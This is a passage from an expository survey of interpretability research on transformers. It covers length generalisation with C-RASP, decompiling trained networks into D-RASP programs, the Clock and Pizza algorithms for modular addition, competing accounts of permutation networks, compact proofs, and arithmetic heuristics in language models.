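- Nobody adds the penalty on distant attention in practice, although Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting weights have a similar effect in wide networks.
- Position vectors must contribute to the computation in the same way wherever in the context the task begins.
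- The transformers in the proof have no layer normalisation, and they scale attention scores by the logarithm of the input length.

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), a later paper on an extension of the language, still relies on an idealised learner.

The theorem doesn't give a value for $N_0$. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length from the size of a C-RASP program, even if the program has only two layers of counting. For any system of equations such as $xy = z$ whose solutions must be whole numbers, the proof constructs a program that accepts a string only if the numbers of times its letters occur solve the system. This program differs from one that rejects everything exactly when the system has a solution, but the shortest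 string on which they differ may be extremely long. An algorithm that calculated a sufficient training length would make it possible to find out whether the system has a solution by testing all strings up to that length. No algorithm can do this for every system.

The situation is better for transformers that compute with a fixed number of bits, as real ones do. For these, Yang and colleagues prove that training on inputs of length exponential in the program's size is enough for generalisation, and that some programs need inputs that long. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) also gives bounds for fixed-precision networks, because C-RASP is too broad a class for this purpose. An exponential bound is little help in practice. The theory explains why a program that works at every length makes generalisation possible, but a short program does not guarantee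 that training on 50 tokens will be enough.

Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. They used eight algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as correctly nested brackets. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. Networks generalised on the 13 and failed on languages without a program. One of the languages the networks failed on requires only that the last symbol other than *e* be *b*. Because Huang and colleagues had written programs or proved that none exist, these results depend much less on hindsight than Zhou's list of hard tasks.

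### Turning a trained network into a program

All of this evidence comes from the networks' outputs. A network might generalise on exactly the tasks that have C-RASP programs and still compute its answers in another way. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) set out to extract the program from the weights. They used small GPT-2-style transformers trained in the ordinary way, unlike the networks that Friedman and colleagues built to be readable.

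Their method first rewrites the whole network in a language called D-RASP (decompiled RASP). Its attention uses softmax weights instead of all-or-nothing selection, so it can reproduce a transformer exactly. A program begins with two variables at each position $i$: $t_i$, a list with a 1 for the token that is there and 0 for every other token, and $p_i$, which records the position in the same way. The residual stream starts as $Et_i + Pp_i$, where $E$ and $P$ hold the token and position vectors. If $M$ combines a head's query and key matrices, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ multiplies out to four terms:

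$$(Et_i + Pp_i)^{\top} M (Et_j + Pp_j) = t_i^{\top}(E^{\top}ME)\,t_j + t_i^{\top}(E^{\top}MP)\,p_j + p_i^{\top}(P^{\top}ME)\,t_j + p_i^{\top}(P^{\top}MP)\,p_j$$

Each term becomes one line of the program. The rows and columns of the matrices in brackets stand for tokens or positions rather than arbitrary dimensions of the residual stream, so a reader can look up how strongly the token "23" attends to the token "6".

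Later layers work the same way but combine more variables. With four heads per layer, and each MLP split into one part per variable, the number of variables grows tenfold at every layer, from 2 to 20,000 after four layers. Each head has a separate line for nearly every pair of variables, so the program grows from 56 lines for a one-layer network to 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer network.

The second step removes the lines that don't matter. Huang and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each connection. A closed gate blocks information about the input by replacing whatever passes through with a learned constant. Gradient descent adjusts the gates to leave as few open as possible while keeping the outputs close to the original network's. The method never has to handle all 16 million lines, because it first cuts connections between whole heads and MLPs and then splits only the remaining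 ones into separate variables.

The last step is to replace each remaining matrix or MLP, where possible, with a simple operation from a prepared library, such as "the key equals the query". In the published programs, this worked for 34% of the attention matrices, 30% of the matrices that produce output scores, and 19% of the MLP operations. A person has to work out what the others do by looking at their entries or at sample inputs and outputs.

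Huang and colleagues trained a one-layer and a four-layer network to find the most frequent token. The full programs had 56 and 16,201,616 lines, but pruning reduced both to the same three lines. The pruned program spreads attention evenly over the input to compute each token's share of it, then uses these shares as output scores.

Every variable in an extracted program is a quantity the network's weights compute, or a close replacement for one, so there is much less room for invention than with the flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues criticised. But closing gates shows only that the remaining lines are enough to reproduce the outputs. It doesn't test whether the network responds as the program predicts when someone replaces a variable's value with its value on another input.

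### The program for copying

The clearest result is the program for copying a string of distinct tokens. Leaving out the special cases for the first and last tokens, it consists of two attention operations:

`a1 = aggregate(select(k=pos, q=pos, k == q-1), token)`

`a2 = aggregate(select(k=a1, q=token, k == q), token)`

The first line labels every position with the token before it. The second finds the position whose label equals the current token and copies the token from there. Suppose the network has to copy 14, 23, 6, 9 and has already written 14 and 23:

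| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | 14 | 23 | **6** | 9 | separator | 14 | 23 |
| Label (`a1`) | – | start | 14 | **23** | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 |

The current token, at position 7, is 23. Only position 3 has the label 23, and its token is 6, so the network writes 6. It then looks for the position labelled 6, finds the token 9 there, and so on. This mechanism, which interpretability researchers call an induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

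The program also shows when the method fails. If the string were 14, 23, 14, 9, two positions would have the label 14, and attention would return a mixture of 23 and 9. This explains why strings with many repeated tokens are much harder to copy. Working from theory, Zhou and colleagues had written the same program by hand in 2023 as their solution to this task, and a trained network turned out to contain it.

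Other extracted programs are also easy to follow. One handles strings of nested brackets in which at most four brackets are open at once. Attention gives it the fractions of the text so far that are opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. It allows another opening bracket only if

opening − closing < 4 × start

Since there is always one start marker, comparing these fractions is the same as checking whether fewer than four brackets are open. For example, after three opening brackets, the left side is 3/4 and the right side is 4 × 1/4 = 1, so a fourth is allowed. After four opening brackets, both sides are 4/5, so a fifth is not allowed.

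### Which networks could be decompiled

For each of 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, Huang and colleagues trained many networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and kept the one that did best on longer inputs. They then extracted programs using inputs of up to 150 tokens. They counted an extraction as successful if, on at least 90% of inputs, the program matched the network's answer at every position that mattered.

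| | Network generalised | Network did not generalise |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 decompiled | 0 of 3 decompiled |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 decompiled | 0 of 3 decompiled |

They conclude that networks which generalise often run simple RASP-like programs, and that those that don't seem to rely on "more entangled, non-program-like mechanisms". The extracted programs support the first claim well, at least for these tasks, but the second is harder to establish.

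Some of the networks in the right-hand column had not learned their tasks. On inputs of up to 50 tokens, the network for parity was right 94% of the time and the one for binary addition only 50%. Comparing networks that learned the same task equally well is more informative. Of two networks that copied distinct tokens perfectly up to length 50, one was still 99% accurate at 101 to 150 tokens, and it could be decompiled. The other had four times as many heads in each layer and twice as many layers, but its accuracy fell to 8% at 51 to 100 tokens and to zero after that, and the method found no program for it.

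Even this comparison has a flaw, because the 90% test includes inputs too long for the second network to answer reliably. About two thirds of the test inputs were longer than 50 tokens. A program that matched the network perfectly up to 50 tokens and gave correct answers beyond that would agree with it on only about a third of the inputs, and so would fail the test. To pass, a program must also reproduce the network's mistakes, which may have no short description.

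In an appendix, Huang and colleagues took six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate up to 50 tokens but failed on longer inputs, and repeated the extraction on the shorter inputs alone. This time they could decompile three of the six. For the other three, the match with the original network stayed close to zero. So for half of these networks, decompilation had failed only because the test included longer inputs. They point out that a program fitted to short inputs can't explain why a network fails on long ones, since it no longer matches the network there. That is a good reason to include long inputs, but it doesn't show that the network has no program for the short ones.

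Layer normalisation causes a further difficulty. It divides by a standard deviation that varies with the input, and the exact rewriting in D-RASP requires replacing this division with multiplication by a constant. In every algorithmic network that resisted decompilation, this replacement alone changed too many answers. Such a network might still run a short program that uses the division.

Huang and colleagues reply that replacing layer normalisation usually works in networks that generalise, which are the networks where earlier work predicts short programs. This is partly circular, because the study is meant to test that prediction. Another experiment in the appendix is more convincing. When they kept the original layer normalisation and only removed connections, most of the networks that had been hard to decompile still needed a large share of their connections, so their computations do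 seem to be more complex, whatever role normalisation plays.

The formal languages show that the requirement can also cause decompilation to miss a program. Five networks were 100% accurate at 101 to 150 tokens but couldn't be decompiled because they depended on normalisation. One of them handled brackets nested up to three deep. The networks for depths two, four and twelve all produced similar bracket-counting programs, so it would be odd if the network for depth three worked entirely differently. Another of the five learned a version of the rule about the last symbol other than *e*, which has no C-RASP program. Huang and colleagues suspect that their test strings for that language were too easy.

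Chance matters too. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks on which some network had generalised, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting point. On most tasks, the number that generalised was the same as the number they could decompile, but at least six of the 80 networks break the pattern:

| Task | Generalised (of 10) | Decompiled (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Find the commoner digit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 |
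| Copy a string in which no pair of neighbours repeats | 10 | 7 |
| Copy distinct tokens in reverse order | 8 | 9 |

The first row includes two networks that have a faithful program but fall short of 90% accuracy on long inputs, so a program can describe a network correctly even when the network makes mistakes on the task. On counting, only one network in ten generalised, even though the task has a short program and training on the same data sometimes finds it. Whether a task has a short program therefore doesn't fully predict what a particular network will learn.

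In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Bakalova (2026) limits the claim to small models and simple tasks. The networks had at most four layers, and each learned a single task. Like GPT-2, they used a separate learned vector for every position, while newer language models usually represent position in other ways. Huang and colleagues chose this design because the theory of length generalisation is most developed for it. The choice may matter, since Zhou and colleagues found that networks with rotary encodings, a common alternative, generalised less well to longer inputs on several of the same tasks. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be rewritten as a short RASP program, because its training text is so varied, but they suggest that it may contain short programs for particular tasks.

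## An algorithm found in a trained network: modular addition

Three years before Huang and colleagues decompiled transformers into D-RASP, researchers worked out by hand how a small trained transformer does modular addition. The network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number *p*. A clock does the same with *p* = 12, where 10 + 3 = 1. Every input is a pair of numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, so the network never receives longer inputs. Generalising here means giving correct answers for pairs left out of training, and researchers can check every pair because there are only *p*² of them.

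### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) treated operations like this as tables with missing entries. They trained a small transformer on some of the entries and tested whether it could fill in the rest. Each number is an arbitrary token, so the input doesn't show that 5 comes after 4. On division modulo 97, with half the table as training data, the network got nearly all the training examples right in under 1,000 steps of gradient descent. It hardly generalised until about 100,000 steps, and it took nearly a million to get the held-out examples right. The researchers named this delayed generalisation grokking.

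The delay grew quickly as the training data shrank. On another task, when the network had 25–30% of the table, removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the median delay by 40–50%. With weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, the network needed less than half as much data as with most other changes to training. The networks failed to generalise on some tables. For *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, they only memorised the training examples, even with 95% of the table.

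Grokking alone doesn't show that a network has found an algorithm; the evidence for that has to come from the weights. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, observed grokking in linear regression, where the model is too simple to learn an algorithm. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks.

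### Adding by rotating

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 pairs. They concluded that it places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation:

1. For a few frequencies *k*, the embedding turns each number *x* into the point with coordinates cos(2π*kx*/*p*) and sin(2π*kx*/*p*).
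2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the points for *a* and *b* into the point for *a* + *b*. Writing *w* for 2π*k*/*p*, they use the identities cos *w*(*a*+*b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb* and sin *w*(*a*+*b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*.
3. The output weights compare this point with the point for every candidate answer *c* and add up the results over the frequencies.

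Apart from a weight for each frequency, the score of a candidate is

$$\mathrm{score}(c)=\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* equals *a* + *b*, give or take a multiple of *p*.

Take *p* = 7, *a* = 5 and *b* = 4, so that the right answer is 9 − 7 = 2. At frequency 1, the point for 5 is (−0.22, −0.97) and the point for 4 is (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give (−0.22 × −0.90) − (−0.97 × −0.43) = −0.22 for the cosine and 0.97 for the sine, which is the point for 2. With frequencies 1 and 2, the candidates score as follows:

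| Candidate *c* | 0 | 1 | **2** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Score | −1.12 | 0.40 | **2.00** | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Frequency 1 alone would put the right answer only 0.38 ahead of its neighbours, and adding the second frequency widens the gap to 1.60. Extra frequencies matter much more for larger moduli, because frequency 1 alone would give a gap of about 0.0015 with *p* = 113.

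### Evidence from the weights

Nanda and colleagues looked for these waves with a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into cosine and sine waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present in the embedding, and the rest of the network used five of those six: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights from the MLP's neurons to the output scores were well approximated by ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, the cosine or sine of *a* + *b* explained at least 93% of the variance in the MLP's activity. The score formula, with one fitted weight per frequency, explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores.

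The researchers also tested the description by removing parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, which suggests that most of what the formula leaves out is noise rather than a missing part of the algorithm. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's activity made the network perform worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability.

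This is unusually good evidence for a program in a trained network, and nobody designed the network to be readable. Nanda and colleagues showed what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but not how its neurons compute the output from the input.

### What happens before test accuracy rises

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for its beginnings earlier in training, using two measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies are kept in its scores, so it falls as the algorithm forms. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those frequencies are removed from the scores, so it is low as long as the network relies on memorised answers.

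| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The algorithm therefore forms gradually over thousands of epochs in which test performance hardly changes. Test accuracy jumps only during the clean-up, when weight decay removes the memorised answers. In these experiments, the networks never grokked without weight decay or another form of regularisation. But Power and colleagues' million-step run used no weight decay, so something else in training can also cause grokking.

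*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nobody could have calculated restricted loss at epoch 2,000 without knowing the five frequencies. Researchers can therefore use the measures to explain the jump in hindsight, but couldn't have used them to predict when it would happen.

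Later theoretical work helps explain where the frequencies come from. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) predicts that a simplified two-layer network learns them one at a time, starting with those strongest in the encoding of the numbers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces each neuron's final frequency to its random starting weights, which would explain why networks trained on the same table learn different frequencies.

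### Clock and Pizza

Step 2 of the algorithm multiplies a number that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*. Attention can do this because attention weights depend on the input and scale the values. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on addition modulo 59 with its attention weights fixed, so that attention could only add the two embeddings. The network still learned the task, but with a different algorithm. They call this algorithm the Pizza and Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock.

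The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points, which lies inside the circle. In the example with *p* = 7, 5 sits at 257° and 4 at 206°, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 231°. Doubling this angle gives 463°, or 103° after a full turn, which is where 2 sits. The weakness of the method is that some midpoints lie close to the centre. The numbers 6 and 3 also add up to 2, but they are almost opposite each other, and their midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre, compared with 0.90 for 5 and 4. The scores shrink by the same factor:

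$$\mathrm{score}(c)=\sum_k\left|\cos\left(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right)\right|\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

At frequency 2, however, 6 and 3 are next to each other and their midpoint is 0.90 from the centre. A network with several frequencies can therefore compensate for the pairs on which each one works poorly.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by reducing the embedding to a single circle. The Pizza formula then explained 99% of the variance in the network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. Accuracy fell to 33% with one circle but was 91% with three, and the errors occurred at particular distances between *a* and *b*, as the Pizza formula predicts. A network with ordinary attention kept 100% accuracy with three circles, regardless of that distance.

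They then trained networks that blended fixed and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention grew, the networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Some networks may use Pizza at some frequencies and Clock at the rest. So changing the architecture can change which program training finds, even when it doesn't affect accuracy.

Many networks seem to use neither algorithm. Among the networks that got every test pair right, 34% of those with one layer had circular embeddings, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out what these networks compute. Their criterion for a circle was strict, so some of these networks may have nearly met it. Still, the famous algorithm describes a minority of the networks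 in these experiments.

### One algorithm at two levels of detail

Zhong and colleagues established that the MLP doubles the angle by running it on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how it does so. Each neuron has its own direction φ. It measures how far the midpoint lies along that direction, outputs zero if the result is negative, and adds a wave shifted by 2φ to the scores. If the directions are spread evenly around the circle, the sum over neurons approximates an integral with a simple value:

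$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\max\left(0,\cos\left(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right)\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The neurons work like the thin rectangles students add up to estimate the area under a curve. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) takes a similar idea further for hand-set weights, proving that neurons with random phases add correctly modulo an odd prime with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

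Yip and colleagues also found that the Clock formula fits the scores of a Pizza network better than the Pizza formula does, with an *R*² of 0.98 against 0.86. Each neuron carries a weaker wave at twice its main frequency, and these waves strengthen the scores for pairs that lie opposite each other, so the scores look like the Clock's even though the network adds by the Pizza method. A good fit to the Clock formula, which was part of Nanda and colleagues' evidence, therefore doesn't show which method a network uses.

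McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods are versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a set, and the two sets have only one number in common. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, but a neuron can still narrow the answer down to a set. At frequency 2 with *p* = 7, for example, the wave rises and falls once over the numbers in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. The neuron responds to a run of neighbours in this list that includes the right answer. Neurons with other frequencies use other orders, and adding up the neurons' outputs singles out the answer.

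This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number needs to grow only logarithmically with *p* for the right answer to keep a reasonable lead over the other candidates. For *p* = 113, their formula gives at least a 50% chance that four random frequencies put the right answer 0.4 ahead of every other candidate. In their trained networks, both Clock and Pizza, the number of frequencies closely fitted a logarithmic curve.

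The proof assumes that each neuron computes a wave of a single frequency, which the paper's experiments support for networks of one to four layers. The common description also leaves out the step where Clock and Pizza differ. Whether two networks run the same program then depends on how much detail the description includes, much as two sorting routines can use the same method but store their data differently. The common description is enough to predict how many frequencies a network will learn, but predicting which pairs it will get wrong after losing a circle requires a more detailed one.

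Parts of the algorithm also appear outside these toy networks. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a neuron in a model trained on a compositional arithmetic task almost exactly matched the pattern theory predicts for frequency 11. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same products of sines and cosines in a model that draws the sum of two numbers given as pictures.

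### Two accounts of the same networks

Modular addition is a group operation, and so is applying two reorderings, or permutations, of the same objects in succession. Five objects have 120 permutations, and applying two of them in the opposite order can give a different result. Two teams trained small networks to combine these permutations and reached different conclusions, although they used the same architecture, with one hidden layer and no attention.

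Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns each permutation into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and then multiplies the result by the inverse of each candidate's matrix. The candidate's score is the trace of this product, the sum of its diagonal entries. For ordinary 5 × 5 permutation matrices, the trace is the number of objects that stay in place. It is highest when the candidate equals the combination of the two permutations, because the candidate's inverse then puts every object back where it started. Modular addition fits this scheme too. Its matrices are rotations, whose trace is twice the cosine of the angle, which gives Nanda and colleagues' score formula. In the main network, scores of this kind from two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the real scores, and using them in place of the real scores reduced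 the test loss by 70%.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, found no sign of matrix multiplication except in a trivial case with 1 × 1 matrices. They think the neurons test simple facts, such as whether the combined permutation moves object 1 to place 5. The first permutation moves object 1 to some place, and the second moves the object in some place to place 5. The combined permutation moves object 1 to place 5 only if these two places are the same. Each of the five possible places has a different number (−4, −2, 0, 2 or 4). One permutation adds the number for its place to the neuron's input and the other subtracts the number for its place, so the contributions cancel exactly when the places match. Twenty-five such tests are enough to identify any of the 120 permutations.

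Sets of permutations that agree on such a fact are called cosets. When Stander and colleagues removed every neuron that did not respond to cosets, 126 of their 128 networks kept the same accuracy. They also replaced each neuron's max(0, *x*) with the absolute value of *x*, so that a neuron's output would be zero only when its two inputs cancel. The average loss dropped from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The coset account predicts this improvement, but they saw nothing in the matrix account that would predict it.

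The two accounts are hard to tell apart from the network's outputs because counting the facts that a candidate shares with the right answer gives scores much like the trace. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, examined the weights and found that each account was partly right. The main set of matrices for permutations of five objects rearranges five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. A neuron's input from a permutation is how far one of these vectors lies along a fixed direction after the permutation's matrix has moved it. This input depends on the matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues said, and is the same for every permutation in a coset, as Stander and colleagues said.

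The new account also explains why networks learn one set of matrices far more often than another of the same size. The common set needs only five vectors, while the rare one needs ten. A full circuit has a neuron for every pair of vectors, so it needs 25 neurons for the common set and 100 for the rare one.

Wu and colleagues then repeated the earlier interventions on a network that the coset account can't describe, and got results in the same direction as before. Interventions like these can refute a description, but Stander and colleagues' results supported the coset account less than they seemed to.

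### Scoring a description by the length of a proof

To judge between such accounts, Wu and colleagues used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The method turns a description of a network into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least some number. A good description should allow a short proof, with a proven minimum close to the true accuracy.

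The main part of such a proof is a program that takes the network's weights and returns a lower bound on its accuracy. A separate mathematical argument shows that the bound never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A program that always returns zero meets this requirement but is uninformative. A program that runs the network on every possible input gives the exact accuracy, but it requires no understanding of the network and takes far too long for most networks. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations its program performs.

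They tried this on 151 one-layer transformers without MLPs, trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copy what they attend to. This suggests a way to check fewer inputs. Attention takes a weighted average, so a network that is right on suitable inputs with at most three different numbers must also be right on mixtures of them. To cover the input 9, 50, 20, 31, it is enough to check inputs made of 50, 31 and 9 and inputs made of 50, 31 and 20. Other proofs consider only two numbers at a time and assume the worst case for the rest.

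| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (%) | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92 | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 2³⁰ |
| Three numbers at a time | 95.3 | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 2¹⁴ |
| Two numbers at a time | 70.2 | 2²¹ (2 million) | 2¹³ |
| Two at a time, attention simplified further | 31.6 | 2²¹ | 2¹² |

The last column estimates how many numbers a proof still has to take from the network because the description doesn't supply them. Understanding how the network works shortens the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points, but even shorter proofs lower it much more. The guarantee also depends on the details of the description. One step in the third proof relies on knowing that some parts of the computation hardly vary. Without that step, the guarantee halves to 34.9% for a proof of about the same length.

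Gross and colleagues couldn't find a short argument for the copying step, so they had to multiply out its matrices. They also had a more general problem with small errors. Approximating the matrices behind the attention scores one by one introduced only a small error each time, but the proof had to assume that these errors combined in the worst possible way, which made the guarantee worthless. In the real network, the errors mostly don't combine this way. There may be no short explanation of why they don't, in which case even a correct description would permit only a weak guarantee.

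Yip and colleagues found a similar gap between measured and provable error on modular addition. The sum over neurons in their main network differs from the exact integral by 3–5%. Without trying every pair of inputs, they could prove only that the difference is at most 48–70%, depending on the frequency. Any bound below 100% is informative here, but they could not account for how gaps and overlaps between the rectangles cancel out.

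On permutations, the method separated the competing accounts. Wu and colleagues' description implies a symmetry, so a single run of an idealised network settles the answer for every input. The rest of the proof limits how far the real network's scores can stray from the idealised ones. They applied it to 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects:

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy (%) | Average time (seconds) |
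|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 100 | 2.20 |
| Wu and colleagues' account | 50.4 | 0.75 |
| Coset account | 0 | – |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and zero for roughly half. Many of the failures were networks that depart from the description, for example because some of the pairs of vectors have no neuron. The earlier tests had not revealed this because all 100 networks had the properties that both teams had reported. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks.

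A tight guarantee is strong evidence for a description, because the program checks it against the weights on every input. An elaborate map of the kind Sutter and colleagues warned about would make the proof longer, which would count against its score. A guarantee of zero is much weaker evidence against a description. Wu and colleagues admit that they may have made the coset proof more pessimistic than necessary, and the coset account is partly right about the neurons.

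*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they measure an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. So far, researchers have written these proofs by hand and only for small networks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) names the difficulty of writing them by hand as the main obstacle to using them on larger models.

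## Algorithms and heuristics in language models

The networks that learned modular addition were trained only on that task. A language model's training data contains sums scattered among recipes, news and code, and training reinforces anything that helps to predict the next token. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides most research on how such models add into studies that find evidence of an algorithm and studies that find a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of partial rules like those in Friedman and colleagues' sorting program.

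### Telling the two apart

An algorithm is a single procedure that handles every input in its range. The school method of addition goes through the columns from right to left, and each column needs only one value from the columns before it, the carry. A heuristic covers some inputs and usually narrows the answer down without settling it ("if both numbers are near 50, the answer is near 100"). The difference should show up in experiments:

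| | Algorithm | Collection of heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one part | Causes errors across the whole range | Causes errors mainly on the inputs that part covers |
| Intermediate values | Later steps share a value such as the carry, and replacing it changes the answer predictably | Many separate contributions add up, and no single value determines the answer |
| Errors | Trace back to a particular step, such as a lost carry | Depend on which rules happen to cover the input |

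A collection of heuristics can still be exact. Here are four invented rules for 226 − 68, applied to five candidate answers:

| Rule | 148 | 153 | 157 | **158** | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | no | yes | yes | **yes** | yes |
| Between 140 and 160 | yes | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
| Even | yes | no | no | **yes** | yes |
| Leaves 3 when divided by 5 | yes | yes | no | **yes** | yes |
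| Rules met | 3 | 3 | 2 | **4** | 3 |

Only 158 meets all four. One could write thousands of such rules as a program that checks each condition, adds up the votes and returns the answer with the highest total. It would run without the network's weights, so it would count as a program description. But it would lack most of what made programs attractive. The school method stays the same length however large the numbers get, while the range rules need new entries for every new range of numbers, as a lookup table does. We also can't use rules for numbers below 1,000 to predict what the network will do with larger ones.

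### Neurons that respond to number patterns

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The models had to add, subtract, multiply and divide numbers that each fit into one token, which in the smaller Llama are the whole numbers up to 1,000.

Replacing one part's output at a time with its output on a different problem identified the parts of the network that matter. A few attention heads copy the operands and the operator to the last position, and the MLPs do most of the remaining computation. When everything outside this circuit of heads and MLPs was fixed at its average output, the circuit scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 is the full model and 0 is a model with every part averaged. The scale compares the right answer's score with that of the highest-scoring token, only on problems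 the full model gets right, so 0.96 doesn't mean that the circuit explains 96% of all answers.

In the later MLPs of the smaller Llama, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of operands and saw recognisable patterns. One neuron is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to different features, such as an even operand. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern.

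Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems matching that pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had less effect on other problems. This fits the prediction for heuristics in the table above. The remaining accuracy is also expected, because each problem matches several patterns. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer that matched a given problem reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training the researchers examined.

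The account explains errors less well. If the model fails where it has too few rules, the problems it gets wrong should match fewer neurons, but in a sample of 100 they matched more. The neurons' combined contribution to the right answer was slightly weaker on those problems, but this explains little about why the model fails on one sum and not another.

A neuron whose rule is to respond when the *result* is between 150 and 180 must receive input that depends on the result. If earlier layers supply that input, many of these neurons may be using the same intermediate value, as the steps of an algorithm would.

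### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for that value. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them right. The researchers found that nine quantities describe much of the residual stream at a number's token. One is the number $a$ itself, and the other eight are its coordinates on four circles:

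$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right),\quad \sin\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right)\qquad\text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

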